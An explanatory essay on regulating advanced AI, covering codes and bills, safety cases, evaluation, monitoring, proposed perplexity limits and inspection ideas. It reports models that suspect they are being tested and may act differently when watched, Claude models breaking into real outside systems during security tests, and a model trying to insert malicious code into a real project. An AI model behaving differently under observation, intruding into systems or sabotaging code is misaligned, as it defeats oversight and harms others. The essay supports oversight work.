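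The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. It gives developers a way to meet binding duties in the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to test their riskiest models, normally with outside evaluators, and to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, they must not proceed until they have reduced the risk. Each developer writes its own criteria, though the EU's AI Office can challenge them.

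| Rule | Main duty of a large developer | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or accept strict safeguards | Result |
| SB 1047, vetoed version | Take reasonable care, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Mostly process, partly result |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | Publication, plus the developer's own process |
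| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Publication, plus the developer's own process |
| EU code | Assess risks, and stop if they exceed the developer's own limit | Process |

### What developers can offer as evidence

The simplest evidence is a capability test. If a model cannot complete the steps of a dangerous project even when experts help it, it is probably not much use to a criminal. This argument gets weaker as models improve. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

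Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and outsiders can measure some of these too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a general way past a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold from one generation of models to the next, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

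It is harder to show that a model will not misbehave of its own accord. A model that fails once in 100 attempts on average still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and a popular model may receive more requests than that in an hour.

Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. It divides its argument about misbehaving models into numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and gives reasons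 for each. The claims are about likelihood, and one limitation the report lists is that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because those who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Anthropic similarly infers from experience with earlier models that its current ones are unlikely to have a severe hidden problem. That experience is reasonable evidence as long as the new models resemble the old ones, and Anthropic does not rely on it alone.

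An outsider could catch such errors if the developer let it see enough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the report itself, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. The assessors had much better access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing material. That is more honest than omitting the material without saying so, but readers still have to trust METR on much that they cannot check.

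### Models that suspect a test

All this evidence is less useful if a model behaves differently during a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

If the same were true of the 300 clean tests, only 12 would be free of that suspicion. A model that misbehaved 22% of the time when it suspected nothing would have about a 5% chance of passing all 12. This is the most pessimistic reading, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. But the finding makes it very hard to work out how much evidence the other 288 tests provide.

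Anthropic's own figures help only a little in judging whether its models are safe. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The pseudonymous cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it mostly makes the model more careful, the tests overstate the model's safety. The model's written reasoning can't settle the question, because it may leave out what influenced the model.

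In AISI's tests, two earlier Anthropic models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. AISI could not conclude that they never would, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised them as tests. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by hiding from patients whether they are getting the drug. Evaluators can similarly try to make tests look more like ordinary work, but more capable models are better at telling the difference.

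Volkswagen's software also recognised when it was being tested, and researchers caught it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in normal use and investigate when something goes wrong. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats both as necessary parts of oversight, alongside audits before release. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

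### Care now, or a halt until safety is shown

Supporters of a reasonable-care standard can argue that courts have applied it to doctors and engineers for generations despite this kind of uncertainty, and that it requires more as knowledge grows. The standard can also require more than an industry's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

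But the radios were cheap and already on sale. A court can blame a developer for skipping a known test, but it can hardly blame one for not running a test that nobody has invented. Courts also usually apply the standard after the harm has happened, when compensation may be possible for a lost barge but not for an epidemic. Reasonable care is a sensible minimum for repairable harms, but it is much less convincing for the disasters that led legislators to write these bills.

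Others therefore want to stop developing the most advanced AI until someone shows that it is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. Thousands signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their position resembles medicines law, which generally bars companies from selling a drug until they have shown that it is safe and effective.

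In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

If the systems would have been safe, a halt would make people wait longer than necessary for new treatments and other benefits. It would also need agreement among all the countries where companies can train such models. Deciding when to end it would be difficult too. If the condition were strict proof, the halt would probably be permanent. "Scientific consensus" is more achievable, but scientists would still need to agree on what evidence would convince them, and at present they don't. Those who want a halt can reply that this disagreement is itself a reason to wait, and that reply is strong when it concerns systems that nobody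 could switch off or correct.

### A limit that moves with the science

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a middle course in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

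Unlike the technology-forcing laws for cars and trains, the proposal sets no deadline. Developers could take as long as they liked but would have to stay below the limit in the meantime. A company that wanted to build a more capable system would have a commercial reason to fund research on monitoring.

So far OpenAI's proposal is mostly an outline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set an initial limit, say who would check compliance or include any consequence for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes may be right, but OpenAI did suggest a measure, which gives critics something specific to test.

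The measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, because on average it is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

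Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

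That comparison comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), which also reports Kaplan's other two objections. Developers could change their training in ways that worsened the loss figure without weakening the model. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so has an interest in this debate, but OpenAI itself published the loss figures that support Anthropic's main point.

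Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea despite similar doubts. They give a deliberately silly example of gaming, in which a model never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z. Auditors would notice that but might miss something subtler. They also worry that developers would save up better training methods and progress very quickly once the limit rose. Still, they consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, since it is at least a number.

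### How far the comparison with cars holds

The Clean Air Act directly limited the pollutants cars emitted, in grams per mile. Regulators have no comparable measure of the danger an AI model poses. They can measure its capabilities, the computing power used to build it and how long its safeguards last, but nobody fully understands how these relate to danger. A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is therefore more like a limit on engine size than a limit on exhaust.

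Failures are also harder for outsiders to see, because only a developer and those it gives access to can search its transcripts, whereas anyone with the right equipment can test a car on a public road. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth, from January 2026, came to light only in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

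Most failures so far have been reversible. In July 2026 an Anthropic model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during one of AISI's tests, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters people have already downloaded. The harm from an attack that kills thousands would also be irreversible.

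The D.C. Circuit compared the two possible mistakes and therefore favoured a delay for carmakers. The same comparison could favour strictness for an AI system that might cause irreversible harm, even though a needless halt would be expensive. It probably would not favour strictness for a model only slightly better than those already in use.

### What an inspector could check

Regulators can set useful requirements without a measure of safety itself. No manufacturer can prove that a safe will never open for a burglar, for example, but testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools, and insurers may ask for a particular rating. A regulator could likewise require a model's safeguards to withstand attacks by an independent team for a set number of hours, and raise the number as methods improve. This requirement would cover misuse by people but not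 a model's own misbehaviour.

To check for misbehaviour, an inspector could test the developer's monitoring. Suppose the inspector adds 100 records of known violations to the developer's ordinary logs and the monitor detects 80 of them. If the monitor has also flagged 40 real violations, the true number is probably nearer 50. AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating in AISI's own tests, checking it against examples that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the amount of cheating detected as a minimum, because real cases may be better hidden than the examples. As with tests of unlearning, the inspector would have to keep changing the planted cases.

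The inspector could also compare the developer's safety case with the underlying evidence. Companies can reasonably withhold some of that evidence from competitors, but not from an inspector bound by confidentiality. METR's right to disclose that a conclusion depends on redacted material currently rests on a contract with the company, and would be worth putting into law.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An inspector could check the division of computing power most easily, using equipment and electricity records. The amount of research done by AI may matter more for pacing development, but that figure depends on how a company counts a researcher's work when an AI has written most of the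 code.

The least burdensome requirement would be a shutdown drill. An inspector would pick a model at random, order the developer to stop every copy it runs, and time how long that takes. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models this way, and a developer can't pass the drill by writing a better document. But the drill wouldn't cover copies on other people's computers, so the rules would also have to require strict security for the model's parameters.
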